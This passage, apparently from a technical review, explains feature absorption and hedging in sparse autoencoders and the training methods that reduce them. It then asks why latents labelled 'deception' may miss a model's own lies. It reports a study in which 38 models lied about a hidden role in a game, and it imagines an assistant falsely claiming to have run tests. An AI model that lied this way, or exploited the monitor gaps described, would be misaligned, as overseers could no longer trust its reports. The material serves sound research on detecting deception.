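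The researchers then let one of the rarer concepts occur only together with the common one, without changing how often it occurred. The common concept's latent stopped firing whenever the rarer concept was present, and the decoder direction of the rarer concept's latent became a mixture of the two. The SAE still recovered the other two concepts perfectly. It had enough latents for every concept, and the concepts' directions did not overlap, so the hierarchy alone accounts for the failure.

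In that experiment, a concept always had strength 1 when it was present. When the researchers let the parent's strength vary a little, the parent latent sometimes fired weakly instead of turning off. They called this partial absorption.

| Parent's true strength | Child's true strength | Parent latent | Child latent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.22 | 1.27 |
| 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.12 | 1.27 |
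| 0.75 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.26 |

The child latent adds the two directions in a fixed proportion, so it cannot follow changes in the parent's strength. If its decoder direction has length one, at strength 1.27 it supplies all of the child and about 0.78 of the parent. The parent latent supplies the rest of the parent, which is 0.22 in the second row and 0.12 in the third. In the last row the parent's strength is below 0.78, so the parent latent adds nothing. A monitor that ignored readings below 0.5 would miss the parent in all three rows where the child is present.

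Absorption can occur even when the child sometimes appears without the parent. In another run, 5 percent of the child's occurrences were without the parent, and the parent latent fired at 0.67 when both were present, compared with 1.00 when the parent was alone. Absorption also appeared in a type of TopK SAE, even though it has no penalty on activity. This SAE limits the number of active latents, so covering parent and child with one latent leaves room for another concept, which improves the reconstruction.

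### The missing S in "short"

To test whether this happens in a real model, Chanin and colleagues studied spelling in Gemma 2 2B, using Gemma Scope dictionaries of about 16,000 and 65,000 latents. Spelling is convenient because anyone can list the true cases. Each prompt gave a few words with their first letters, then a new word whose first letter the model had to supply. The researchers trained a linear probe for each letter on the activations at the new word, then compared each probe with the latent whose encoder vector was most similar to it.

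The latents did worse than the probes in every dictionary. Letter latents tended to have high precision and low recall in dictionaries with few active latents per token, and the reverse in dictionaries with many. The S latent described above comes from a layer-3 dictionary of 16,000 latents and has an F1 score of 0.81. It misses some words that the probe classifies correctly and that the model can spell, including "short".

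On the word "short", the latent for that word fires instead. Its decoder direction has a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the S probe, about a fifth of the S latent's. But it fires about five times as strongly on "short" as the S latent does on the words it detects, so it adds a similar amount of the S direction.

The researchers then tested whether the model uses this contribution. They took the model's score for the correct letter, subtracted its average score for the other 25, and measured how far this margin fell when they ablated each latent. Ablating the "short" latent lowered the margin by more than 6, while every other latent had an effect well below 0.5. To check whether this effect came from the S direction, they removed that direction from the latent and repeated the ablation, and the large effect disappeared.

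A cosine similarity of 0.12 is consistent with the earlier arithmetic for a child latent with a lot of content of its own. If the probe gives the parent's true direction, the rest of the "short" vector is about eight times as long as its S part. Representing both parts with one latent would avoid about 94 percent of the sparsity penalty for firing the S latent.

### Measuring how often absorption happens

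Together these tests are strong evidence of absorption, but only for one word in one dictionary. To measure it more widely, Chanin and colleagues automated the search. For each letter, they first use sparse probes to find the main latents, counting a split when an added latent raises the F1 score by more than 0.03. They then collect the words that the full linear probe classifies correctly but on which none of the main latents fire, and use approximate ablation to find the latent with the largest effect on each word.

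A word counts as a case of absorption if this latent's cosine similarity with the probe is above 0.025 and its effect is at least 1.0 larger than that of any other latent. The absorption rate is

absorption rate = words with absorption / words the linear probe classifies correctly

Suppose the probe correctly identifies 1,000 words that begin with S, the main latents fail to fire on 300 of them, and 120 of those 300 meet both conditions. The absorption rate is then 12 percent, although the main latents miss 30 percent of the words. The other 180 misses might involve several absorbing latents at once, or be unrelated to absorption.

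The absorption rate rose with dictionary size and was higher when fewer latents were active per token. Mean rates reached about 35 percent, varied widely between letters, and showed no clear trend across layers. Chanin and colleagues also found absorption in SAEs they trained for two other small open models, Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B.

The effect of size makes sense because a larger dictionary has room for more latents that each cover a single word, and any of them can absorb part of a letter feature. Making the dictionary less sparse reduces absorption but tends to make the letter latents less precise. Chanin and colleagues concluded that adjusting size and sparsity was unlikely to solve the problem. Later researchers have changed the training method instead, for example in Matryoshka SAEs, which nest small dictionaries inside larger ones.

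The researchers chose all three thresholds by inspecting the data. They report similar results for any cosine threshold between 0 and 0.05 and any gap in effect between 0.5 and 3. They also think the rate is probably an underestimate, because it leaves out partial absorption and cases where several latents absorb the parent together. But Shi and colleagues note that nobody has estimated how often the method counts something as absorption when it isn't. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026), an audit of a standard set of SAE tests, left out the absorption metric, so it doesn't provide an estimate either.

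The method also depends on the probe. A word enters the calculation only if the probe classifies it correctly, and a latent can count as absorbing only if it points partly in the probe's direction. If the probe has learned something that only correlates with the concept, the absorption rate will describe that correlate instead. This is a small problem for first letters but a larger one for abstract concepts.

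The method stops working in later layers. Around layer 18 of Gemma 2 2B, attention moves information about the first letter from the word to the position where the model will answer. Ablating a latent at the word then has almost no effect, so the measured absorption rate would be close to zero even if absorption continued. Chanin and colleagues suggest a version without ablation, which calculates how much of the activation's component along the probe direction comes from each latent. This version could cover every layer and include partial absorption, but it would not show that the model uses each latent's contribution.

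Figures from different papers may not be comparable, because some researchers use "absorption" for a different effect. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, use it when a dictionary represents apples, bananas and pears by a single fruit direction, so that the parent survives and the children disappear. In their mathematical model, k children can be present at once. Each adds the shared parent direction plus a part of its own with length α, and the SAE pays a fixed price λ for every active latent. Separate child latents cost kλ, while a single parent latent costs λ plus a reconstruction error of α²k. The parent alone is therefore cheaper when

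λ > α²k / (k − 1)

This happens when two children are present, α equals 1 and λ is above 2. It never happens when only one child is present, because that child's latent reconstructs the activation exactly for the same penalty. The earlier table assumed one child at a time, which is why it was the parent that disappeared there.

### Why an optimal dictionary rules out most parent-child pairs

The proof by Chanin and colleagues shows that full absorption is better than every other point along one path of possible dictionaries. As Shi and colleagues observe, this does not show that the best possible dictionary absorbs, since a quite different dictionary might do better. Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, identifies properties that any optimal dictionary must have. One is that no latent turns on only while another is active.

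This rules out exactly the pairs that people would expect to find, such as a latent for dogs that fires on every dog and a latent for labradors that fires only on labradors. Suppose a dictionary had such a pair, with decoder directions d₁ for dogs and d₂ for labradors, both of length one. Let their strengths be z₁ and z₂, and let ε be a very small number. Whenever the labrador latent is on, reduce the dog latent's strength by εz₂, and change the labrador direction to d₂ + εd₁. The reconstruction stays the same:

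(z₁ − εz₂)d₁ + z₂(d₂ + εd₁) = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂

The dog latent's activity has fallen by εz₂. The labrador direction has become longer by about ε cos θ, where θ is the angle between the two directions, so the labrador latent's penalty has risen by about εz₂ cos θ. The total penalty has fallen by about εz₂(1 − cos θ), which is positive unless the directions are identical, so the original pair was not optimal.

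The change is possible only because the dog latent is always on when the labrador latent is. If the labrador latent sometimes fired alone, the dog latent's strength would have to go below zero on those inputs, which an SAE does not allow. Dorrell's general condition accounts for this. For two latents, let z₂ be the child's strength and m its average over all inputs, including those where it is off. Then −cos θ must lie within the range that (z₂ − m)/m covers while the parent is off. A strict child is always at zero on those inputs, so the range is the single value −1, and cos θ must be 1.

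An optimal dictionary can avoid the problem by splitting dogs into breeds and having no general latent. It can also keep a "dog" latent that fires only on dogs that no breed latent covers. In both cases the latents are mutually exclusive, and such sets are stable. Dorrell describes absorption, the second case, as splitting in which one of the categories is "none of the others".

Dorrell shows that if the dictionary has a latent for dogs but none for labradors, the optimal dog direction must include some of the labrador direction, even if the model stores the two at right angles. A general latent can therefore fail to fire on more specific concepts that have their own latents, and its direction can be distorted by those that don't.

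Dorrell tested the condition on an SAE for a middle layer of GPT-2 small. The 3,700 latents active enough to check form about 14 million ordered pairs, and none violated it. The result fits the theory, but the test is fairly easy to pass because the condition depends on the range of a latent's strengths, not on how often they occur. For two latents at right angles, a single token on which the child fires alone with strength m is enough to satisfy it, and m is tiny for a latent that is usually off. Still, the same SAE violated the condition on text unlike its training data, so the test can fail.

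Passing the test does not rule out absorption. The condition is necessary but not sufficient for an optimum, and the artificial child that occurred alone 5 percent of the time still partly absorbed its parent. The theory also assumes that each latent can take the best strength for each input, while a real SAE must calculate them all with one simple encoder.

### Whether training reaches the optimum

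Training may also stop far from the optimum. In *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, Plascencia (2026) generated data from 256 concepts packed into 64 dimensions, up to half of which occurred only with a parent concept. An earlier proof had shown that for one parent and one child, the best dictionary has one latent for the parent and one for the two combined. Plascencia trained 200 SAEs under ten combinations of settings to see when they recover the true concepts and when they merge them.

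None of the 200 SAEs recovered all the concepts or merged any two of them. Recovery required every concept to have its own latent with a cosine similarity of at least 0.95, and a merger required a latent very close to a mixture of two concepts, with a substantial share of each. The SAEs reconstructed the data almost perfectly, but the typical concept's closest latent had a cosine similarity of only about 0.5 to 0.7. The share of latents that were active was about 10 to 28 times the share of concepts that were present. Plascencia calls this a diffuse solution.

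Longer training made no difference in the one setting where Plascencia tried it. A further 3,300 runs with a more common training procedure, covering all 165 combinations of settings, also produced no full recoveries and no mergers. A third of these runs could not have recovered every concept, because their dictionaries had only 128 latents.

Plascencia's experiment weakens any claim that hierarchy must cause clean absorption in a trained SAE. It does not show that absorption is rare in language models, where Chanin and colleagues observed it directly. The runs without parent-child pairs had an average of about eight concepts present at once, a more crowded setting than the four-concept experiment, and the SAEs lacked some refinements that developers commonly use. The definition of a merger would also exclude a latent like the one for "short", whose direction almost entirely represents "short"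 itself.

Plascencia lists several possible reasons for the gap between theory and training, including the simple encoder, the number of concepts and the path that training takes, but does not say which is responsible. The optimality results are therefore best read as explaining why absorption occurs when it does, while how often it occurs for a given concept has to be measured.

### Absorption beyond spelling

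*Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (Dalili and Mahdavi, 2026) reports two measures of absorption in GPT-2 small for ten families of everyday concepts, including weekdays, countries, colours and animals. Full absorption is how often all of a concept's main latents are below a threshold while another latent explains much of the concept. Mean absorption also counts partial cases, by measuring how much other latents contribute when the main ones fall short.

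For BatchTopK, a common variant of the TopK SAE, mean absorption was 55 percent for the ten families and 25 percent for first letters. Full absorption was 30 percent and 21 percent, respectively. First-letter spelling may therefore understate the problem for more meaningful concepts, although part of the difference could come from how models represent some of these families. Dalili and Mahdavi argue that models arrange them in more complicated shapes than a single direction, such as a ring for the months. An SAE then needs several latents to cover the ring even if no latent has absorbed a parent.

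Their results also show that counting only the cases where a latent doesn't fire at all can miss much of the absorption. In an SAE for Mistral-7B, a larger open model, mean absorption for first letters was 66 percent, but full absorption was only 17 percent.

None of the ten families is a safety concept. Chanin and colleagues warn that absorption matters to anyone who relies on a latent to track deceptive behaviour, but they did not test a deception latent. As of late 2026, no published study seems to report an absorption rate for deception, sycophancy, power-seeking or any similar concept.

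To show absorption in such a study, researchers would have to find a second latent that fires on lies the deception latent misses, adds the deception direction there, and changes the model's behaviour through that direction when they ablate it. A list of missed lies would not be enough, because the deception latent might be narrower than its label, as the "brain sciences" latent may have been. The researchers would also need a reliable probe for deception, which is much harder to get than one for the letter S.

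The ablation step is also difficult, because lying has no equivalent of a single correct letter whose score researchers can track. They could ask the model for a one-word answer that it has a reason to falsify, and measure how each latent affects the choice between the true and false words. This would cover only simple lies, but it would allow a direct comparison with spelling.

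## Training methods that try to keep general concepts whole

The loss of a Matryoshka SAE, unlike that of a standard SAE, rises when a general latent stops firing on cases that a narrower latent covers. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) introduced the design, which is named after Russian nesting dolls. One dictionary contains several smaller ones, and each must reconstruct the activation using only its own latents.

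A simple example comes from a small model trained only on children's stories. In a dictionary of 300 latents, one latent fired on female words such as "she", "girl", "Lily" and "Sue". In a dictionary of 1,000, the corresponding latent no longer fired on "Lily" or "Sue", because each name had its own latent. A Matryoshka SAE with 25,000 latents also had a latent for each name, but its general latent still fired on both names.

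### How nested dictionaries work

The encoder computes the strength of every latent once, as in any SAE. The decoder then makes several reconstructions, each from a longer stretch of the same list of latents. The reconstruction from the first m latents is

x̂ₘ = c + Σᵢ fᵢ(x) dᵢ, for i from 1 to m

and the loss adds up the errors of all the reconstructions:

loss = Σₘ ‖x − x̂ₘ‖²

For Gemma 2 2B, Bussmann and colleagues trained a dictionary of 65,536 latents with five values of m: 2,048, 6,144, 14,336, 30,720 and 65,536. A latent among the first 2,048 affects all five errors, while one after position 30,720 affects only the last, so common, general concepts tend to appear early in the list and specific ones late. The formula leaves out a small term that revives dead latents. It has no sparsity penalty because this SAE limits the number of active latents directly. In versions with a penalty,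 each nested dictionary adds its own.

The earlier example of absorption shows what the extra errors do. A parent concept p is present on 25 percent of inputs, and a child concept c accompanies it on 5 percent. Suppose the inner dictionary contains only the parent latent, and the full dictionary contains both.

| Average over all inputs | Separate latents | Absorption |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error, inner dictionary | 0.05 | 0.10 |
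| Activity, inner dictionary | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| Squared error, full dictionary | 0 | 0 |
| Activity, full dictionary | 0.30 | 0.271 |

When the parent latent does not activate on p + c, the inner dictionary reconstructs nothing, and its squared error on those inputs rises from 1 to 2. With a penalty of λ per unit of activity, the total loss is 0.05 + 0.55λ for separate latents and 0.10 + 0.471λ for absorption. Absorption therefore lowers the loss only if λ is above about 0.63, whereas in a standard SAE any positive λ is enough.

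At an average of 40 active latents per token, the absorption rate for first letters was 0.05 in the Matryoshka SAE and 0.49 in a BatchTopK SAE of the same size. The Matryoshka SAE needed one latent per letter on average, and the BatchTopK SAE needed three. The Matryoshka SAE's reconstructions explained 70 percent of the variance in the activations, compared with 72 percent for the BatchTopK SAE, and it took about 50 percent longer to train.

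These rates come from SAEBench, a standard set of SAE tests, and are not comparable with those in *A is for Absorption*. Bussmann and colleagues say the SAEBench measure also counts words on which a letter latent fires too weakly and other latents make up the difference.

### Feature hedging

The inner dictionary in the example can reduce its error below 0.05 only by distorting the parent latent. With that latent pointing along p and no latent for the child, the dictionary misses all of c whenever the child is present. Tilting the parent latent's direction from p to p + 0.24c (rescaled to length one) lowers the average error to about 0.038, because the latent then fits the parent and child together better, although it fits the parent alone slightly worse.

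Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Feature Hedging*, named this effect and showed that it happens in training. They trained an SAE with a single latent on artificial data with these frequencies, and the child's share of the latent was about a quarter of the parent's. Raising the sparsity penalty did not help, because the tilted latent fires on the same inputs as before.

Hedging can also occur between concepts that aren't parent and child. If two concepts tend to occur together, a latent for one can pick up some of the other's direction, although a strong enough sparsity penalty prevented this in the artificial data. If they are negatively correlated, the latent picks up a negative amount of the other's direction, and the penalty makes no difference. Suppose a dictionary has a latent for deception but none for secrecy, and the two often appear in the same passages. The deception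 latent could then fire weakly on honest secrecy, such as plans for a surprise party. This would lower the latent's precision, whereas absorption lowers recall.

| | Absorption | Hedging |
|---|---|---|
| What causes it | Pressure to use few latents | Pressure to reduce reconstruction error |
| Latents available | Both concepts have one | One concept has none |
| Relation between the concepts | Parent and child | Any correlation |
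| Effect on the general latent | Changes its encoder | Changes its encoder and decoder |
| Effect of a larger dictionary | Worse | Better |

To measure hedging in language models, Chanin and colleagues took a trained SAE, added 64 latents and continued training. If an old latent's decoder direction included part of a concept that had no latent of its own, it should lose that part once a new latent represents the concept. They measured how far the old directions moved along the new ones, subtracted the movement along random directions, and used a copy without the added latents as a control. Hedging decreased with SAE size and was much more severe at 4,096 latents or fewer, but it was still present at 65,536, the largest size they tested.

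In one case, a single added latent came to respond to style sheets in web pages. The old latent that lost the most of the new latent's direction responds to "rel", an HTML attribute often used to link style sheets. The new latent seems to represent a special case that the more general old latent used to cover.

The inner levels of a Matryoshka SAE are narrow dictionaries, so they should hedge. Chanin and colleagues confirmed this in artificial data with one parent feature and three child features. They also noticed that hedging adds some of the child features to the parent's encoder, while absorption subtracts them. The two errors nearly canceled when the inner loss had a quarter of the outer loss's weight.

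On Gemma 2 2B, the researchers varied the weights of five nested levels, with ten training runs per setting. Giving each level about three quarters of the weight of the next larger one beat both a standard SAE and an ordinary Matryoshka SAE on several tests, including sparse probing and splitting. But heavier inner levels did better on a test of removing unwanted correlations, and the researchers could not explain why. They also showed that a single set of weights cannot always balance every parent with its children, so some latents may still absorb while others hedge.

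### Penalties on overlapping latents

A combined latent points partly in its parent's direction. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2025), in *OrtSAE*, use this overlap to discourage absorption directly. For each latent, they find the other latent with the most similar decoder direction, square the cosine similarity, and add the average to the loss:

penalty = γ × average over i of (maxⱼ cos(dᵢ, dⱼ))²

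Comparing every pair of latents in a dictionary of 65,536 would be slow, so at each step the method shuffles the latents into eight blocks and compares only those in the same block. With 70 active latents per token, absorption was 65 percent lower than in a traditional SAE, and reconstruction was slightly better than in a Matryoshka SAE.

In the running example, the combined direction has a cosine similarity of 0.71 with the parent, so the squared overlap is 0.5, compared with 0 for separate latents. The latent for "short" that absorbed the first letter S had a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the S probe, or 0.014 when squared. The penalty may therefore have little effect on latents that have only a small component along a general direction but activate very strongly.

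*C2R* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) adds a second ingredient, cross-sample consistency. The usual sparsity rules apply to each token separately. C2R instead calculates the norm of a latent's strengths across a whole batch of tokens, which is the square root of the sum of their squares. For each latent and its nearest neighbour, the penalty is the sum of their two norms, multiplied by their squared cosine similarity. Here is the running example for a batch of 100 tokens.

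| | Separate latents | Absorption |
|---|---|---|
| Total activity | 20 + 5 + 5 = 30 | 20 + 5√2 ≈ 27.1 |
| Sum of the two norms | √25 + √5 ≈ 7.24 | √20 + √10 ≈ 7.63 |
| Squared cosine similarity | 0 | 0.5 |
| C2R penalty before scaling | 0 | about 3.8 |

Total activity favors absorption, while the norms favor separate latents. The norms alone would still allow partial absorption, because in this example their sum is lowest when the child latent carries a third of the parent's strength. The cosine factor gives complete separation the lowest penalty.

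Jin and colleagues prove that the norms discourage absorption above a threshold that depends on how strongly the parent appears by itself compared with what the child adds. Of the 4,555 absorbing pairs they checked in trained SAEs, 88.1 percent met this condition. The norms protect a parent least when it rarely appears without its child.

Both penalties treat similar directions as a fault. If a model stores fraud and white lies as overlapping directions, the correct latents would also overlap, and the penalties would push them apart. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that C2R may suppress distinct features whose directions are moderately aligned.

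### Tying the encoder to the decoder

Absorption in the running example depends on the parent latent's encoder vector, p − c, being different from its decoder direction, p. A tied SAE uses the same vector for both. If that vector is p, the parent latent's value is 1 on both p and p + c, so no threshold can separate the two inputs.

Absorption can still occur in a tied TopK SAE, because only a limited number of latents can fire on each input. Suppose only the strongest latent can fire, and the dictionary contains two tied latents, a parent with direction p and a combined latent with direction (p + c)/√2. On p alone, their readings are 1 and 0.71, so the parent latent fires. On p + c, the readings are 1 and 1.41, so the combined latent fires and reconstructs the input perfectly, while the parent latent does not fire even though p is present.

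Tying the encoder and decoder weights does not prevent hedging, because hedging changes both in the same way. Chanin and colleagues calculated the loss of a tied SAE with one latent and two concepts, and it was always lowest when the latent mixed the two. Jin and colleagues did not include a tied SAE in their benchmark.

### Hierarchies built into the dictionary

A Matryoshka SAE orders its latents but doesn't specify which belongs to which. Cao, Nhat and colleagues (2026), in *Tree SAE*, arrange latents in layers and can assign each one a parent from an earlier layer. A latent with a parent may fire only if the parent does:

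fᵢ*(x) = fᵢ(x) if the parent fires, and 0 otherwise

As in a Matryoshka SAE, the latents up to each layer must reconstruct the activation on their own. During training, an algorithm moves child latents that have not fired for 10 million tokens to parent latents whose inputs still have large errors.

Dorrell's result on optimal dictionaries ruled out latents that turn on only while another is active. A Tree SAE requires such pairs, so finding them in one is not evidence that the model organises its concepts in the same way. The requirement also forces a child latent off whenever its parent is off. If a deception latent fails to activate on a phishing email, any phishing latent below it must stay off too, and a monitor that would have caught the email through the phishing latent can no longer catch it that way. The reconstruction loss discourages such failures but can't rule them out.

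On GPT-2 small, with about 24,000 latents, Tree SAEs had roughly as little absorption and splitting as Matryoshka SAEs and reconstructed the activations better. But many of the Tree SAEs' latents were dead, which Cao and colleagues attribute to the rigid structure.

They also found that firing patterns are a poor guide to meaning. Researchers often call one latent the child of another if it fires almost only when the other does. By this test, a latent for "Republican" and "Democrat" was a child of a latent for times such as "today" and "morning", because the time latent fires weakly on those political words. Another latent fired on 20 percent of all tokens with no recognisable theme, and most narrower latents would have counted as its children.

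Cao and colleagues therefore added a test of direction. They trained a linear probe to detect when the child fires, and required the decoder directions of both parent and child to be among the five closest to the probe's. Tree SAEs had far more passing pairs than the other designs, but some of their pairs still failed. Passing shows only that the two directions overlap. Ablation is needed to test whether the model uses the general concept when it handles the special case.

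### The methods on one benchmark

Jin and colleagues make the most direct comparison, using 65,536 latents for Gemma 2 2B, with about 100 active per token. The table's Gemma figures are averages over five training runs at layer 12, while the figures for the two larger models come from single runs at layer 20. An output score of 1 means that replacing the activations with the reconstruction leaves the model's predictions unchanged.

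| | Absorption, Gemma 2 2B | Absorption, Llama 3 8B | Absorption, Qwen3 8B | Output score, Gemma 2 2B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | 19.1% | 14.7% | 0.7% | 0.9621 |
| Matryoshka | 3.6% | 3.5% | 0.3% | 0.9597 |
| OrtSAE | 8.2% | 9.8% | 0.3% | 0.9615 |
| C2R | 6.6% | 4.1% | 0.2% | 0.9628 |

Matryoshka training had the lowest absorption on Gemma and Llama. Jin and colleagues write that C2R had the lowest absorption on both of the larger models, but their figures support this only for Qwen. On Gemma, the confidence intervals for C2R and OrtSAE overlap for both absorption and splitting. All four methods needed between 1.04 and 1.10 latents per letter on the splitting measure.

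The main argument for C2R is that it reduces absorption without making reconstruction worse. However, Matryoshka training worsens the output score by only about a quarter of a percentage point, and at layer 20 of the same model it tied with C2R for the best score. Worse reconstruction may not even be a bad sign. On the artificial data in *Sparse but Wrong* (2025), SAEs whose latents mixed several concepts reconstructed much better than the correct dictionary.

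Matryoshka training also scored highest on two tests that ablate latents. One starts with a classifier that has learned a false association, such as between nurses and women, and checks whether ablating the gender latents makes it classify professions more accurately. Matryoshka scored 0.117, C2R 0.105, OrtSAE 0.086 and BatchTopK 0.035. This test is closer than the spelling test to how a safety researcher might use an SAE, although its concepts still have plenty of labelled examples.

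The absorption rate of the ordinary BatchTopK SAE differed more between models than the rates of different methods did on any one model. A low rate on one model and layer is therefore a poor guide to the rate on another.

### Gemma Scope 2

Some public dictionaries already use Matryoshka training. In December 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) released Gemma Scope 2 for its Gemma 3 models and suggested using it to study jailbreaks and differences between a model's stated reasoning and its internal state. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) report in *Gemma Scope 2* that they used Matryoshka training for the SAEs. They initialized each encoder as a copy of the decoder but did not tie the weights, so the two could change separately during training.

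The collection covers models from 270 million to 27 billion parameters, with dictionaries of 16,000 to 1 million latents at four depths in each model. For the chat models, McDougall and colleagues continued training the SAEs on conversations containing Gemma's own replies. These SAEs are therefore better suited to studying an assistant's lies than the Claude 3 Sonnet dictionaries, whose training text included no such chats.

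Researchers still have to choose among these dictionaries. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) points out that nesting does not guarantee that training will produce the same latents across runs or sparsity levels. Gemma Scope 2 includes repeated runs with different random seeds for some settings, so researchers can check whether a safety-labelled latent reappears.

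### Why lower absorption for letters may not help with lies

The evaluations in these papers use first letters, parts of speech, professions, sentiment, programming languages, news topics and facts about places and people. None tests deception, sycophancy or refusal. Bussmann and colleagues list their reliance on first-letter tasks, mostly with a single model, as a limitation.

First letters may also be an especially favorable case for Matryoshka training. The extra losses protect a general latent only when it belongs to a smaller dictionary than the latent that might absorb it. Each first letter occurs in many tokens, so its latent is likely to take an early position. A latent for deception would help reconstruct far fewer tokens and could easily land in the last group, which holds 34,816 of the 65,536 latents in the Gemma 2 2B design. If the latent for white lies is in the same group, only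 the full reconstruction includes either of them, and the usual incentive for absorption returns.

Choosing the nested sizes at random for each batch would reduce this problem, because almost any two latents would sometimes fall on opposite sides of a boundary. Bussmann and colleagues tried random sizes but chose fixed ones for Gemma 2 2B because the fixed sizes scored slightly better on the benchmarks. Those benchmarks contained no rare safety concepts, so they did not measure whether random sizes protect such concepts better.

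C2R may have a similar problem with rare concepts, since its penalty is weaker for latents that seldom fire. Jin and colleagues looked for a link between frequency and absorption among the 26 letters. Rare letters such as Q and X had absorption rates below 10 percent, but even Q is far more common than an assistant concealing its own error.

Someone monitoring a Gemma model for lies would therefore need to measure the deception latent's recall directly, on statements that the model has evidence against. A Matryoshka SAE could keep the "starts with S" concept intact and still have a deception latent that misses most of these statements.

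## What named deception latents miss when a model lies

Suppose a latent labelled "lying" fires on 9,700 of 10,000 lies, and the 300 it misses are all lies that an AI assistant tells about its own work, such as claiming to have run tests that it skipped. The latent's recall is 97 percent overall, but zero on the lies that matter most for safety. A researcher who checked 50 of the lies at random would have about a one in five chance of seeing none of the 300, and could dismiss one or two misses as noise. The gap becomes obvious only when recall is measured separately for each kind of lie.

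Few researchers have tested named deception latents on lies that a model itself tells. One of the most direct attempts used a game.

### The Secret Agenda game

*The Secret Agenda* (DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) adapted the party game Secret Hitler, in which players belong to hidden factions. Each model read a transcript of the earlier rounds and learned that it was the leader of the Fascists, who win immediately if the other players elect their leader president. Two players then asked it directly which side it was on. The rules forbade lying but made clear that nobody would enforce the ban. The model would probably lose if it admitted its faction, but it might win if it lied. Because the prompt stated the model's role, it was clear which answers were lies.

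All 38 models lied at least once. Each model had between 2 and 30 trials, and Grok 3 lied in only 2 of its 10. The prompt told models to play ruthlessly to win, so the results don't show how often they would lie without that instruction.

For Gemma 2, the researchers searched a Gemma Scope dictionary of about 16,000 latents for labels related to dishonesty. Four of the latents they found did not fire during most of the lies. Their labels were deception and betrayal, deception and manipulation, falsehoods in political speech, and misinformation in news. Only one latent, with a label about secrecy in interactions, fired reliably.

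DeLeeuw and colleagues give no firing rates for these latents and no comparison with honest speeches, so even the secrecy result is hard to interpret. The rules describe secret loyalties and hidden roles, and a secrecy latent might fire just as often when a model admits to being a Fascist. The rules also discuss deception in speeches. A latent for text about deception ought to fire on that passage, but the paper doesn't report whether any of the four did.

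For Llama 3.3 70B, the researchers used a dictionary from Goodfire and steered more than 100 hand-picked latents, many of them labeled as related to deception. Suppressing any single deception latent did not stop the model from lying, whereas suppressing a latent for bananas did stop it from mentioning bananas. Suppressing three latents at once occasionally prevented the lie but badly damaged the model's writing. Turning up a latent for people falling for tricks made the model lie on prompts where it otherwise had not. The paper concludes that deception latents in the Llama dictionary also seldom fired during lies, but the Llama experiments it describes in the game are about steering, and a latent that can't prevent a lie might still detect one.

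The team had more success when it ignored the labels. It wrote 149 prompts in which a simulated trader could act on inside information. It sorted a Llama 70B model's answers into those that executed the trade, those that found the trade but didn't execute it, and all others, which it called refusals. It then compared the latents' average strengths on trades and refusals, using dictionaries of about 65,000 latents for an 8B and a 70B Llama model. In plots of the activations, trades and refusals formed largely separate clusters.

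But that comparison did not test lying, because a model can make an illegal trade without saying anything false. In the earlier study that supplied the scenario, the lie came later, when the trader reported to its managers. The four latents that best separated the answers in the 8B dictionary had labels for quantity fields in structured data, securities regulation, financial transactions and trade-execution code. An answer that places an order is likely to contain a quantity and some code, so these latents may have detected only the order.

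DeLeeuw and colleagues describe their findings as preliminary. They had no paid computing resources, lost some of their records when a hosting service closed, and relied mostly on labels written by a language model. Their results are good evidence that searching a dictionary for "deception" can turn up latents that don't activate during an obvious lie, but they don't show why.

### Four explanations for a silent latent

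A latent's label may be wrong. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes a latent that identified places in Italy almost perfectly but was automatically labelled "names of researchers and scientific authors". A latent labelled "deception" could likewise be responding to something else, such as tense dialogue.

The latent may respond to text about lying. If so, its label would be accurate for stories about con artists, but the latent could miss a lie such as "I am a Liberal", which doesn't mention deceit and reads the same whether or not it is true. Labels often describe a broader concept than the latent detects. Kantamneni and colleagues studied a latent for mentions of living rooms that worked almost perfectly on English sentences but did not fire at all on the French phrase.

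A narrower latent may have absorbed the general one. For example, the dictionary might have a latent for false claims about identity that includes the lying direction whenever it fires.

Finally, the dictionary may have no dedicated latent for the model's own lies. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* tested four SAE designs on artificial data with known concepts. Three of them recovered only 7 to 9 percent of the concepts, even though their reconstructions explained about 71 percent of the variance.

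These explanations make different predictions, but some can be true together. For example, if a "deception" latent responds only to stories, the dictionary may or may not have another latent for the model's own lies.

| Explanation | The latent on new stories about liars | Activation along the latent's decoder direction during a missed lie | What carries the information about the lie |
|---|---|---|---|
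| Wrong label | Silent, or just as active on honest stories | Same as in honest answers | Other latents |
| Text about lying | Active | Same as in honest answers | Other latents |
| Absorption | Active | Higher than in honest answers | Mainly one narrower latent |
| No dedicated latent | Depends on what the latent does respond to | Usually the same as in honest answers | Many latents with small shares, or none |

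### A test that would tell them apart

The test requires a set of the model's own lies and honest answers that are as similar as possible in wording and topic. Researchers would first train a linear probe on the full activations to separate the two. If the probe fails on new examples, the layer may not contain the information in a form that a latent could detect, which would be a simpler explanation for why the deception latent did not activate.

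If the probe works, the next step is to test the labelled latent on new stories about liars and similar stories about honest people. If its activations don't distinguish the two, the label is wrong.

To check for absorption, the researchers would take the lies the deception latent missed and measure the model's activation along that latent's decoder direction. In the earlier example of absorption, the activation p + c still has a component of length 1 along p, even though the parent latent is off. Likewise, if another latent has absorbed the lying direction, a missed lie should have a larger component along it than a comparable honest answer. If the deception latent responds only to text about lying, there is no reason to expect a difference.

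The probe can then show which latents carry the information. Let w be the probe's vector. Apart from a constant, its score for an activation x is

w · x = w · c + Σᵢ fᵢ(x) (w · dᵢ) + w · (x − x̂)

Each term in the sum is one latent's contribution, except the last, which comes from whatever the SAE failed to reconstruct. Suppose the score is 10 points higher on missed lies than on honest answers. If a latent for false claims about identity supplies 8 of those points, it is a good candidate for absorption. If instead 200 latents supply 0.04 points each and the other 2 points come from the reconstruction error, the dictionary has no dedicated latent for these lies.

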